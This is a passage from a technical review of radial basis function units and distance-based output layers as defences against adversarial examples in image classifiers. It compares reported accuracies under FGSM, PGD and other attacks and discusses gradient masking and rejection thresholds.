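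A step along a pseudogradient can increase the true loss. De Alfaro acknowledges this but notes that common methods such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, also depart from the true gradient. A pseudogradient can also be zero where the true gradient is not, which would stop training while the loss could still be reduced, though he calls this exceedingly rare in practice. He supports the method with experiments on permutation-invariant MNIST, in which the network receives each digit as a list of 784 numbers. The networks below had mixed hidden layers and an Or output layer, and trained for 30 passes through the data.

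| Units per layer | Accuracy with true gradients | Accuracy with pseudogradients |
|---|---|---|
| 512, 512, 512, 10 | 86.35% | 96.79% |
| 256, 256, 256, 10 | 85.12% | 96.63% |
| 128, 128, 128, 10 | 83.25% | 95.80% |
| 256, 256, 10 | 82.94% | 95.60% |
| 128, 128, 10 | 82.40% | 95.00% |

The smallest network trained with pseudogradients was more accurate than the largest trained with true gradients. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because accuracy had levelled off under both methods. But the comparison switches both substitutes on or off together, so it doesn't show which matters more. De Alfaro's squared-error loss may also have contributed. It leaves the factor e^(−z) in the gradient of the output layer, so an output unit far from its centre gets almost no correction even if it is wrong. With cross-entropy, this factor cancels when an Or unit wrongly gives an output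 near 1.

Pseudogradients also worked in deeper networks. With at least five hidden layers of 128 units, an RBFI network reached 95.53% and a ReLU network 98.11%. A sigmoid network trained with the same loss and optimiser as the RBFI network reached 11.24%, barely better than guessing, so flat regions are a problem for sigmoid units too. The deeper RBFI network was no more accurate than the one with three hidden layers of the same width, which reached 95.80% but trained for 30 passes instead of 20.

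Euclidean RBF units were harder to train than RBFI units even with pseudogradients, especially in deep networks. This surprised de Alfaro, who had expected the smoother Euclidean distance to help. He gives no figures or explanation, but a likely reason is that the Euclidean distance sums over inputs and so grows with their number. Suppose a unit has 512 inputs, each 0.3 away from its stored value, and all scaling factors are 1. The largest squared difference is 0.09, so an RBFI unit outputs 0.91. The squared differences sum to 46, so a Euclidean unit outputs about 10⁻²⁰. A layer of such Euclidean units outputs almost all zeros whatever the input, and pseudogradients can't fix that because they change only the backward pass. Wurzberger and Schwenker had a similar problem in their own networks, where outputs tended to zero as the number of input channels grew, so they divided the distance by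 that number.

### Training with ordinary gradients

Later researchers trained radial layers with true gradients by choosing better starting values, putting linear layers between the radial ones, or using radial layers only at the end of an ordinary network. Wurzberger and Schwenker extended the classical method to deep networks. They run k-means on the data to initialise the first layer, then on that layer's outputs to initialise the next, and so on. They calculate starting weights for the output layer directly with linear algebra, then train the whole network with backpropagation.

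Their units use a Mahalanobis distance with a trainable matrix, written as GGᵀ so that squared distances cannot become negative during training. A full matrix for 784 inputs needs 307,720 parameters per unit, so they also allow a diagonal version with 784. Some of their layers compare small image patches with stored patches, much as a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image. They report results comparable to convolutional networks on image classification and speech emotion recognition, but they call the work a proof of concept and did not set out to build a defence.

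Amirian and Schwenker (2020), in *Radial Basis Function Networks for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used an RBF network as the classifier on top of convolutional layers. To make this work, they modified the training process and introduced a new activation function. They wanted to learn a measure of similarity between images and make the classifier easier to interpret, and did not state resistance to attack as an aim.

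Khanna and colleagues stacked several radial layers and found training much more stable with a linear layer after each one. Before training, they ran k-means on one batch to place the centres of every layer. They then set β = 4/d², with d large enough that at least 95% of the batch lay within d of a centre. At distance d a unit's output is e^(−4), or about 0.018, so nearly every example starts with a usable response from some unit.

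The final layer outputs the logarithm of each class's confidence, which the paper says improves numerical stability. The logarithm also removes the flat region for the correct class, because the loss for that class becomes −log(exp(−βr²)) = βr², whose slope grows with the distance r instead of vanishing. The hidden layers don't use this logarithm, so their slopes can still vanish.

On MNIST, a four-layer network with 200 centres in each hidden layer reached more than 97.5% accuracy on test digits. For colour photographs, Khanna and colleagues trained four or five radial layers on the features of large pretrained networks, such as Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP, and left those networks unchanged. The table compares the accuracy of their radial classifiers with that of ordinary classifiers trained on the same features. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, ImageNet-200 has 200, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000.

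| Dataset | DINOv2, radial | DINOv2, ordinary | CLIP, radial | CLIP, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.6% | 77.9% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Radial layers can therefore classify good features while losing at most about three percentage points of accuracy, even with 1,000 classes. But those features came from pretrained networks made of ordinary units.

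Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller (2026), in *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning*, used ordinary gradient descent to train radial layers and a deep feature extractor together. Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, typically by making its outputs similar for altered versions of the same picture. During training, a small network called a projection head processes the features before the loss is computed. Schliebitz and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU head with pairs of linear and radial layers. In 864 runs, they varied the type of basis function, the number of layers and the number of centres, using five self-supervised methods and four datasets. The feature extractor was always a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

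Feature quality was measured by training a linear classifier on the finished features. On ImageNet-100, the best radial runs averaged 92% accuracy over the five methods, against 90% for the standard heads. On a 50-class set of photographs, they averaged 54%, against 55%. The comparison favours the radial heads because these are the best results from 216 radial runs but only 9 standard runs per dataset. The feature extractor had also been pretrained on a set of images that includes ImageNet-100.

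Gaussian units worked best in these runs, even though their output is nearly flat far from the centre. Multiquadric units, whose output √(1+r²) grows with distance and does not flatten, sometimes caused training to collapse. So a strong gradient far from the centre is not enough to make training succeed. The linear layer in front of each radial layer may make Gaussian units usable, since it can rescale the features into the range where the units respond.

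### Do the remedies keep the response local?

Pseudogradients do not change the function the finished network computes, so an And unit remains local in the inputs with large scaling factors, to a degree that depends on those factors. De Alfaro judged an upper limit of 3 sensitive enough, since a pixel change from 0 to 0.3 can then lower a unit's output by 0.56. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can make the same change. A unit that is hard to train is not necessarily hard to attack, because the attacker can also use pseudogradients to get useful directions where the true gradient is almost zero.

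An Or unit outputs a value near 1 everywhere except close to its stored point, so it is not local. De Alfaro's main network alternates And and Or layers and ends in an Or layer. A high score for a class therefore means that the last hidden vector is far from a stored point in at least one component, which is the opposite of matching a prototype. If an input is far from every centre in the first layer, that layer's outputs are all near zero. The later layers then give almost the same scores for every such input, and the design does not prevent those scores from strongly favouring one class.

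Khanna and colleagues observed this kind of failure in deep networks made only of And-type units. Ordinary training produced centres for all the classes but one and mapped the remaining class to the zero vector. The last layer then placed a centre at zero, which classified that class correctly. Inputs unlike any training data also ended up at zero, so the network assigned them to the same class with high confidence, even though each unit responded strongly only near its own centre.

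Their remedy, the depression mechanism, multiplies each layer's responses by a factor based on the best match in the layers before it, so a poor match in one layer weakens the responses in later layers. If the best response in the first layer is 0.01, the factor in the second layer is 0.0105, which is 0.01 multiplied by a recovery constant of 1.05. Even a perfect match in the second layer leaves a factor of only about 0.011 for the third. At first, the mechanism failed because training made at least one unit in each layer so wide that it responded to almost everything. Khanna and colleagues therefore also multiplied each response by the ratio of the unit's current β to its starting value, which penalises units that become wider.

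With these changes, the MNIST network was less confident on unfamiliar images, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits still accepted 32% of a set of clothing images and 35% of a set of Japanese characters. On CIFAR-10 with DINOv2 features, a familiar image had a 96% chance of receiving higher confidence than an image of a similar but unfamiliar kind, compared with 87% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. However, a method based on Mahalanobis distance reached 98% on the same features without radial layers. None of these tests used adversarial examples.

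The depression mechanism also brings back the original difficulty. It multiplies values between 0 and 1 at every layer, so gradients vanish as the network gets deeper. Khanna and colleagues avoid very deep radial networks for this reason. With pretrained features, the response is local only in the feature space, not in the pixels that an attacker changes. Schliebitz and colleagues did not test adversarial examples either. They followed the standard procedure of using the projection head only for training, so the remaining feature extractor contains no radial units.

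## Do radial units inside a network make it robust?

Once de Alfaro could train networks of RBFI units, he tested them with adversarial attacks. He expected them to resist because an attacker can change a single unit's output only slightly. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* defines a unit's sensitivity as the largest ratio, over all inputs, of the change in its output to the size of the L∞ perturbation, for very small perturbations.

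### How far one unit's output can move

By the linearity argument, an attacker can move a ReLU unit's output by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so its sensitivity is ‖w‖₁. A sigmoid unit's sensitivity is at most a quarter of that, because its steepest slope is 1/4.

Euclidean RBF units and RBFI units both output exp(−r²), where r is the scaled distance from the centre c. The slope has size 2r exp(−r²), which peaks at r = 1/√2 with a value of √(2/e), about 0.86. The sensitivity is this peak value multiplied by the fastest rate at which an attacker can change r. In a Euclidean unit, r is the length of the vector with components u_i(x_i − c_i), and changing every input by ε lengthens that vector by at most ε‖u‖₂. In an RBFI unit, r is the largest absolute value among these components, which grows by at most ε max u_i.

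| Unit | Sensitivity to an L∞ change | Example with 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ‖w‖₁ | 39 if every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 |
| Euclidean RBF | √(2/e) ‖u‖₂ | 72 if every u_i is 3 |
| RBFI | √(2/e) max u_i | 2.6 if every u_i is 3 |

In this example, the Euclidean unit is more sensitive than the ReLU unit because its scaling factors are large. The RBFI unit's advantage also depends on which norm limits the change. Under the L2 norm, the ReLU unit's sensitivity is ‖w‖₂, or 1.4 in the example, while the RBFI unit's stays at 2.6. De Alfaro designed the unit for the L∞ norm and ran all his adversarial attacks under that norm.

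De Alfaro's report prints the RBFI sensitivity as (2/e) max u_i², which is the square of what differentiation gives. The error seems to be only in the printed formula. Multiplying the layers' sensitivities gives an upper bound for the whole network. For a network with four layers and scaling factors of at most 3, the correct formula gives at most 2.573⁴, or about 43.8, while the printed formula would give up to about 1,900. De Alfaro lists 43.72 for this network.

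Even the correct bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.3. It allows each output to change by 0.3 × 43.72, or about 13, but the outputs all lie between 0 and 1. If the correct class has an output of 1 and every other class has 0, the bound rules out a change of class only for ε below 0.011, about three of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

De Alfaro says that these bounds do not characterise robustness accurately. Penalising the bound during training lowered it from about 275,000 to 215 for his ordinary ReLU network, but the network remained very vulnerable to FGSM. The penalty worked better for RBFI networks. Raising the limit on the scaling factors from 3 to 10 increased the bound to 1,073 and made the network easier to attack with PGD. A small penalty then reduced the bound to 232 and restored most of the lost robustness.

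A single RBFI unit with a scaling factor of 3 can lose more than half its output under a perturbation of ε = 0.3. Whether a network resists such perturbations depends on how its units combine, and only attacks on the whole network can test this.

### RBFI networks under attack

De Alfaro compared RBFI, ReLU and sigmoid networks with three layers of 512 units and an output layer of 10, all trained on unaltered MNIST digits. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.3 for every attack.

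| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 67.40 | 79.36 |
| Sigmoid | 96.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 38.78 | 56.57 |
| RBFI | 96.96 | 94.90 | 93.27 | 93.32 | 96.23 |

Iterated FGSM takes ten steps of size ε/10 in the direction of the gradient's sign, recomputing the gradient before each step. The noise test mixes 70% of the digit with 30% random brightness. For PGD, de Alfaro used one trained network of each kind and the first 5,000 test images. Each search started from a random point within the budget and took 100 steps, and AdaDelta, an optimisation method, adjusted the step size. He allowed 20 searches per image and counted the attack as successful if any step produced a misclassified image.

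The RBFI network's measured accuracy falls by less than four percentage points under every attack, but the PGD figure is unreliable, as the ReLU results show. PGD and FGSM are limited to the same set of permitted images, so PGD's 20 searches of 100 steps should do at least as well as FGSM's single step. Instead, the ReLU network kept 67.40% accuracy under PGD but only 1.98% under FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) notes that normally trained networks typically drop to zero accuracy on perturbed inputs.

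De Alfaro attributes this to his PGD following the gradient itself, which mainly changes the pixels with the largest gradients, while FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε. Increasing the number of searches from 20 to 100 made little difference at budgets up to 0.3. A search that misses most of a ReLU network's adversarial examples may also miss those of an RBFI network, so 93.32% is only an upper limit on the RBFI network's accuracy.

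The FGSM results have a different weakness. De Alfaro thought these attacks probably failed because the gradient near a valid image gives little information about where adversarial examples lie, which amounts to gradient masking. The pseudogradients he used for training give a more informative direction, but his report doesn't state whether the attacks followed them or the true gradient.

A follow-up paper, *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019), renames the unit MWD, for "max of weighted distance", and reports attacks on the same kind of network using both gradients. Its true-gradient results for FGSM and iterated FGSM match the 2018 figures to the last digit, so the original versions of these two attacks followed true gradients.

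| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy, true gradients | Accuracy, pseudogradients |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.90% | 85.88% |
| Iterated FGSM | 93.27% | 78.92% |
| PGD | 92.30% | 90.70% |

With the same budget and ten steps, switching to pseudogradients raised the error under iterated FGSM from 6.7% to 21.1%, so gradient masking accounts for part of the original result. PGD was still a weak attack in the follow-up. Even with 100 searches per image, it left the ReLU network with 81.20% accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues did not try combining pseudogradients and sign steps with many more steps and random starts, so the 78.92% accuracy under the pseudogradient attack is also an upper limit on accuracy under stronger attacks.

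Some of the resistance is probably real, because iterated FGSM leaves a ReLU network with almost no correct answers, and Agrawal and colleagues proved substantial accuracy for smaller perturbations. However, de Alfaro took part in both evaluations, and no independent group seems to have published a re-evaluation.

De Alfaro also compared his network with ReLU networks that had undergone adversarial training at ε = 0.3. He judged the RBFI network the best overall because it came first or close to first under every attack. The ReLU network trained on PGD examples did best against PGD but poorly against FGSM and its iterated version. That network's training examples came from the same weak kind of PGD, with one search per image, so the comparison provides little evidence about adversarial training with a strong attack.

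### Why black and white pixels help

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and de Alfaro relied on this when he limited the scaling factors to 3. Suppose an RBFI unit with a scaling factor of 3 stores the value 0 for a pixel, and an attacker can change that pixel by up to 0.3. The attacker can lower the unit's output only to 0.44 if the pixel is 0, and can raise it only to 0.012 if the pixel is 1. The output for the matching pixel is still about 37 times as large, so a layer of such units can pass on much of the right information.

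Photographs don't have this gap. If a class depends on the difference between brightness values of 0.4 and 0.5, the output of a unit with a scaling factor of 3 falls only from 1 to 0.91. A factor of 10 would lower the output to 0.37 but raise the unit's sensitivity to 8.6. Attackers usually get a smaller budget on photographs, which partly offsets the higher sensitivity, but neither paper tested RBFI units on anything except MNIST or built convolutional networks from them.

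A simpler method is to round every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a convolutional network. This recovers the original value of most MNIST pixels when ε is 0.3. In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues quote 70% accuracy for such a network under iterated FGSM, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network in their own test. So a network can achieve high accuracy under attack on MNIST without radial units.

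### An RBF network on top of a trained classifier

Some designs add radial units to an ordinary network. In *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 poster, Vidnerová and Neruda trained a network on MNIST in the usual way, then attached an RBF network to its output. They placed the centres at random between 0 and 1, gave all the units the same initial β, and retrained the whole combined network for three passes through the data. They did this with 30 fully connected and 30 convolutional networks, then attacked them all using FGSM with ε = 0.3. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

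| Initial β | Fully connected, clean | Fully connected, FGSM | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RBF network | 98.35 | 1.95 | 98.97 | 8.49 |
| 0.01 | 97.62 | 2.56 | 98.36 | 15.60 |
| 0.1 | 88.61 | 10.04 | 94.19 | 18.58 |
| 1 | 98.23 | 81.77 | 98.83 | 57.09 |
| 2 | 98.19 | 89.21 | 98.85 | 74.57 |
| 3 | 98.18 | 81.66 | 98.82 | 68.65 |
| 5 | 97.64 | 69.47 | 98.74 | 62.35 |
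| 10 | 80.94 | 21.49 | 97.86 | 64.71 |

The distances between the original network's outputs and the centres explain the results at extreme values of β. For a confident prediction, the original network outputs ten probabilities, one near 1 and the rest near 0. The squared distance from such a vector to a random centre averages 3.3. With β = 0.01, a typical unit outputs about 0.97 whatever the predicted class, so the added network hardly behaves locally. With β = 10, the typical output is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the units are hard to train. The best width lies between the two, but even at β = 2, accuracy under attack ranged from 66% to 95% among the fully connected networks and from 53% to 85% among the convolutional ones.

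The large gain over 1.95% may have come from retraining with local units, which could have made the features more stable. Or the Gaussian layer may have made the loss curve so sharply that the gradient at the clean image poorly predicted the effect of one long step. FGSM results can't distinguish these explanations, and Vidnerová and Neruda used no other attack. An adaptive attacker could ignore the RBF network and follow the gradients of the original output layer. If that layer's probabilities then favor the wrong class, the RBF network receives those probabilities as its input.

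Boytsov (2025) makes the second explanation more plausible, although it tested a small trainable network added in front of a classifier, not radial units. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a randomised ensemble of these combinations kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of strong attacks, but about 18% under an adaptive attack. If an added component can make a classifier look that much more robust under AutoAttack than it is, high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

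### Radial blocks between convolutional layers

In a 2019 paper, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put radial units throughout a convolutional network. At each position in an image, a convolutional layer produces a vector of features. A radial block then measures the distance from this vector to each of several centres, using a matrix to weight directions much as a Mahalanobis distance does. It turns the distances into Gaussian responses, takes weighted sums of them, and appends the results to the original features. Backpropagation trains the centres, the Gaussian widths and the matrix along with the rest of the network.

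The next layer receives both the radial outputs and the unaltered convolutional features, so a perturbation can still travel from the pixels to the output without passing through a Gaussian unit. The design works only if training makes the network rely on the radial outputs, or if the radial blocks improve the convolutional features.

The first tests used MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers. The attacks included FGSM, its iterated version, and a version with momentum. They also included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the class, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

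| Attack | Ordinary network | With radial blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 99.42% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 9.68% | 85.82% |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 0.3, 5 steps | 0.70% | 78.87% |
| Momentum version, ε = 0.3, 10 steps | 0.51% | 64.25% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1, 40 steps | 13.65% | 81.57% |
| SPSA, ε = 0.3 | 32.00% | 70.92% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 18.08% | 98.79% |

Accuracy at ε = 0.3 falls from 86% to 79% to 64% as the gradient attacks go from one step to five to ten, without levelling off. The table includes 40-step PGD only at ε = 0.1, where it lowered accuracy nearly as much as five steps did at ε = 0.3. The 98.79% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner probably means the search stalled, because this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and should eventually succeed on almost every image.

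Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for gradient masking and concluded that it did not explain their results, partly because iterated attacks beat one-step attacks and the network held up against SPSA, which does not use the model's gradients. But SPSA did more damage to the radial network than FGSM or iterated FGSM, which both use those gradients, while it did far less damage than either to the ordinary network. This reversal typically suggests that the gradients have become less informative, though the momentum attack still did more damage than SPSA.

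They also tested the blocks on medical images. For chest X-rays, a large network classified each image by whether it showed any disease. Five steps of iterated FGSM cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to 0%, while the accuracy of the network with radial blocks fell from 74% to 65%. The test set had only 200 images, 107 of them without disease, so a model that always predicted "no disease" would have scored 53.5%.

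In the skin lesion test, networks had to outline each lesion and were scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline and equals 1 for a perfect match. Thirty steps of an attack designed for this task lowered the scores of two standard segmentation networks, U-Net and V-Net. U-Net's score fell from 0.774 to 0.440 without radial blocks and from 0.778 to 0.725 with them. V-Net's fell from 0.807 to 0.387 without them and from 0.821 to 0.694 with them. Adversarial training did slightly better, leaving V-Net at 0.711. With the blocks' matrix and widths fixed instead of learned, V-Net still scored 0.619 under attack, so most of the gain came from adding the blocks rather than from learning those parameters.

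Transfer attacks on the same images again suggest some gradient masking. Images made to fool an ordinary U-Net reduced the ordinary V-Net's score to 0.636, while attacking V-Net directly reduced it to 0.387. For the V-Net with radial blocks, the transferred images gave 0.721 and the direct attack 0.694, so an attacker with full knowledge of the network gained little over one who had never seen it. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues took the direct attack's slightly greater damage as a sign that gradients were not masked, but the difference is much smaller than for the ordinary network. They did not design an attack for the radial blocks, such as one that follows the distances directly or targets the convolutional features that bypass the Gaussians.

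### A Gaussian factor on every unit

*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (Grezes, 2023) leaves no such bypass. Each unit computes its usual weighted sum and activation, then multiplies the result by exp(−‖x − c‖²/σ²), so its output approaches zero far from its centre. In later layers, the output is also multiplied by the largest Gaussian value in the previous layer, so it approaches zero when all of those values do. A very large σ leaves the output almost unchanged, so Grezes could convert a trained network without altering its behaviour on real data. He then retrained it with a penalty on σ² to shrink the active region.

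On MNIST, a converted network retrained for 100 passes with a strong penalty kept 97% accuracy on validation digits and allowed no successful FGSM attacks at any step size. Grezes counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong class more than 50% confidence. Even the smallest step, 1/255 per pixel, made all the network's outputs zero. That step moves an image a Euclidean distance of only 0.11, far less than the usual distance between two handwritten versions of the same digit. Grezes could not explain how the network recognises new digits but rejects such tiny changes to them.

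He then used stronger attacks on convolutional networks that recognise short spoken words. These included one with Gaussian factors trained from scratch and others converted from an ordinary network, with or without retraining. All the networks reached 84–86% accuracy on test recordings. Most of the Gaussian networks resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack better than the ordinary one, but the one with the longest retraining did not. PGD with up to 50 steps fooled all the Gaussian networks as reliably as the ordinary one.

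Grezes did not run PGD on his MNIST networks, so the switch from MNIST to recordings may have contributed to the failure. The network converted without retraining was bound to be vulnerable, since it behaves like the original near real recordings. But the network trained from scratch also failed, and Grezes concluded that changing the neuron's architecture would probably not be enough to protect a network.

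## What does a distance threshold for rejection add?

Radial units inside a network change only how a perturbation travels towards the output. A distance-based output layer can also reject an input instead of assigning it a class, which was one of the original reasons for using such a layer. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gave LeNet-5 a layer of this kind sixteen years before the linearity argument. The system read strings of handwriting, and the software that cut a string into characters sometimes produced half an 8 or two joined digits. The recogniser therefore needed a way to reject images that were not characters.

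### LeNet-5's output layer

LeNet-5's output layer computes the squared Euclidean distance d_k from the feature extractor's 84 outputs to the centre of each class k. LeCun and colleagues chose the centres by hand, drawing each character as a stylised bitmap of 7 × 12 pixels and using its 84 pixel values, coded as 1 or −1, as the centre. If two bitmaps differ in 20 pixels, the squared distance between their centres is 20 × 2² = 80. Characters that look alike, such as a capital O and a zero, have nearby centres. An ambiguous image then gets similar distances for both, and later software can use context to choose between them.

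The bitmaps also kept the network trainable. Each feature passes through a scaled hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at ±1.7159. The bitmaps' target values of ±1 are well inside that range, where the curve bends most, so training does not push the units into the flat ends, where gradients vanish.

With fixed centres, training can simply minimise the distance to the correct one. If the centres can move, this loss has a useless minimum, in which all the centres coincide and f maps every image to that one point. LeCun and colleagues prevented this collapse with a second loss,

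d_y + log(exp(−λ) + Σ_j exp(−d_j)),

where y is the correct class and λ is a positive constant. The logarithm grows when a wrong centre comes close, which keeps the centres apart, and λ stops training from pushing away centres that are already distant. The loss also treats each image as possibly belonging to an extra "rubbish" class, whose distance is always λ. As Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out, the rubbish class wins exactly when the smallest distance exceeds λ, so LeNet-5's loss already contained a rejection threshold.

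Designers soon dropped the RBF output layer. In 2003, Simard and colleagues replaced it with softmax and cross-entropy, and reported slightly higher accuracy and faster training. Habib Zadeh and colleagues say LeNet-5's techniques were tuned for MNIST and hard to reuse on other data. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues say such layers fell out of use because their gradients saturated and their centres were unstable.

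### The deep-RBF network

Habib Zadeh and colleagues revived the layer in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples. They removed the saturating units and used their general distance, with a separate matrix for each class,

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀf(x) + b_k‖_p^p,

where b_k is a trained vector. With p = 1 the distance adds up the absolute values of the components, and with p = 2 it adds up their squares. LeNet-5 is the case where p = 2, A_k is the identity matrix and b_k = −μ_k.

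Written out for one image, their margin loss is

d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j).

LeNet-5's loss, by contrast, mostly penalises the nearest class and stops reducing the distance to the correct class once that class is clearly the nearest. Suppose λ = 50, the correct class is at distance 20 and all the others are beyond 60. The two terms of LeNet-5's loss then cancel almost exactly, while the new loss is 20, so training continues to shrink the distance. Tighter clusters allow a stricter threshold without rejecting more clean images.

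A soft version replaces each max(0, λ − d_j) with log(1 + exp(λ − d_j)). It also gives a rejection score, 1/Π_j(1 + exp(λ − d_j)), which is near 1 when every distance is well above λ. This score exceeds every class score when the smallest distance is greater than a threshold T, which is about λ/2 for large λ. Most experiments used λ = 550, which would put T at about 275, but the designer can instead choose T separately after training.

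On MNIST, networks trained with the first loss classified 99.22% of test digits correctly with the best of eight forms of distance, and 98.46% with the plain squared Euclidean distance. A softmax network with the same two-layer convolutional feature extractor reached 99.06%, which is 16 fewer correct digits in 10,000 than the best distance. None of these networks rejected any inputs.

The winning form used p = 1 and reduced the ten features to two numbers per class. Each distance d_k therefore depends on only two of the ten dimensions of the feature space. The accepted region for each class is narrow in those two dimensions and unlimited in the other eight, whereas the argument for local units assumes that the network encloses each class in a small ball.

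Rejection also lowers accuracy on clean data. Habib Zadeh and colleagues set T so that accuracy on clean digits fell to 98% or 95%. Out of 10,000 digits, the best network then rejects about 120 or 420, respectively, that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### Ambiguity and lack of data

Habib Zadeh and colleagues illustrated the difference between ambiguity and lack of data with three classes of points in a plane. A small softmax network, set to reject any answer below 90% confidence, rejected only points near the boundaries between classes. With a distance-based output layer on the same feature extractor, the network also rejected points in large areas that contained no data.

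A distance threshold rejects ambiguous inputs only if the centres are far enough apart relative to the threshold. If all classes use the same Euclidean distance, a point halfway between two centres that are 10 apart is 5 from each. The network rejects it with a threshold of 3 but accepts it with a threshold of 6. The distance to the nearest centre also doesn't show whether an input was rejected because it is ambiguous between classes or because it is unlike the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this about their own network and leave a formal way of separating the two to future work.

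### Attacks on the deep-RBF network

Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked their networks with the default settings of Foolbox, a package of standard attacks. For each of the first 100 MNIST test images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong digits. The table gives the mean number of these targets reached per image, with the root-mean-square change per pixel in brackets. Multiplying that change by 28 gives the L2 norm. "Noise" means that they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training images. The gradient attack follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

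| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.06% | 1.80 (0.305) | 1.03 (0.050) | 0.66 (0.125) |
| Softmax, noise | 99.12% | 2.18 (0.323) | 1.16 (0.102) | 1.32 (0.161) |
| Deep-RBF | 98% | 0.79 (0.242) | 3.93 (0.175) | 0.60 (0.207) |
| Deep-RBF, noise | 98% | 0.48 (0.416) | 0.76 (0.213) | 0.54 (0.225) |
| Deep-RBF | 95% | 0.36 (0.264) | 1.09 (0.178) | 0.25 (0.206) |
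| Deep-RBF, noise | 95% | 0.15 (0.496) | 0.03 (0.230) | 0.18 (0.193) |

With training noise and the stricter threshold, iterated FGSM succeeded on only 3 of the 900 combinations of image and target. Without noise and with the looser threshold, it succeeded on 393, almost four times as many as for the softmax network. Those successes needed larger changes, 0.175 per pixel instead of 0.050. Since the attacks had no common perturbation budget, the table doesn't show which network is more robust to changes of a given size.

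The attacks were also weak. On the undefended softmax network, iterated FGSM reached its target only about one time in nine, which was worse than single-step FGSM. The low success rates against the deep-RBF networks may also be due to weak attacks.

Another attack, L-BFGS, uses a general optimisation method to look for a small change that produces the target class. It appears to succeed far more often than iterated FGSM. Habib Zadeh and colleagues say that it often succeeds but give no targeted success rate. However, the percentages in their transfer results fit only if L-BFGS succeeded on all 900 combinations against the deep-RBF network with the 95% threshold and no training noise, where iterated FGSM succeeded on 109. The average change was 0.063 per pixel, compared with 0.049 for the softmax network. With training noise, the averages were 0.108 for the deep-RBF network and 0.075 for the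 softmax network.

The deep-RBF networks required changes roughly 30% to 45% larger at that threshold. Even L-BFGS did not always find the smallest changes. On the noiseless network, it found changes of 0.072 with the looser threshold and 0.063 with the stricter one, although every image that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of the L-BFGS images look more like the target digit and might fool a person too. They support this with example pictures but report no test with human viewers.

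Their paper does not state whether the attacks' loss accounted for the rejection threshold. An attack counted as successful only if the network accepted the altered image, so the attacker knew when an image had passed but may not have optimized for acceptance. Untargeted attacks, which only lower the correct class's score, mostly produced images that the network rejected.

The threshold helps most against transfer attacks. Of the FGSM images made to fool the noiseless softmax network, 23.8% also fooled the noiseless deep-RBF network at the looser threshold, and the network rejected another 34.4%. At the stricter threshold, 10.5% fooled the network and it rejected 57.2%. The L-BFGS images made for the softmax network had much smaller changes. At the stricter threshold, the deep-RBF network rejected only 6.6% of them, but just 0.1% fooled it.

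### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Later work on distance-based output layers mostly dealt with unfamiliar data, as the multi-layer radial networks of 2025 also did. van Amersfoort and colleagues call their network DUQ, for deterministic uncertainty quantification. It gives each class the output

K_k = exp(−‖W_k f(x) − μ_k‖² / (2nσ²)),

where W_k is a trained matrix, n is the length of the centre μ_k and σ sets the width. The uncertainty of a prediction is the distance to the nearest centre.

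Two changes made DUQ easier to train than LeNet-5. Each centre is now a running average of its class's feature vectors, keeping 99% to 99.9% of its old value at every update, instead of being moved by gradient descent. The loss also treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, which avoids saturating gradients. On a set of clothing images, DUQ matched the 92.4% accuracy of a softmax network.

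A distance threshold can miss an unfamiliar image if f maps it onto a familiar cluster, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. To prevent this, they add a training penalty that keeps the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the input close to length 1. If the gradient is too large, the outputs jump at small changes in the input, and if it is too small, f ignores differences between inputs. They admit that their explanation is speculative, because features could still collapse in directions the penalty does not check.

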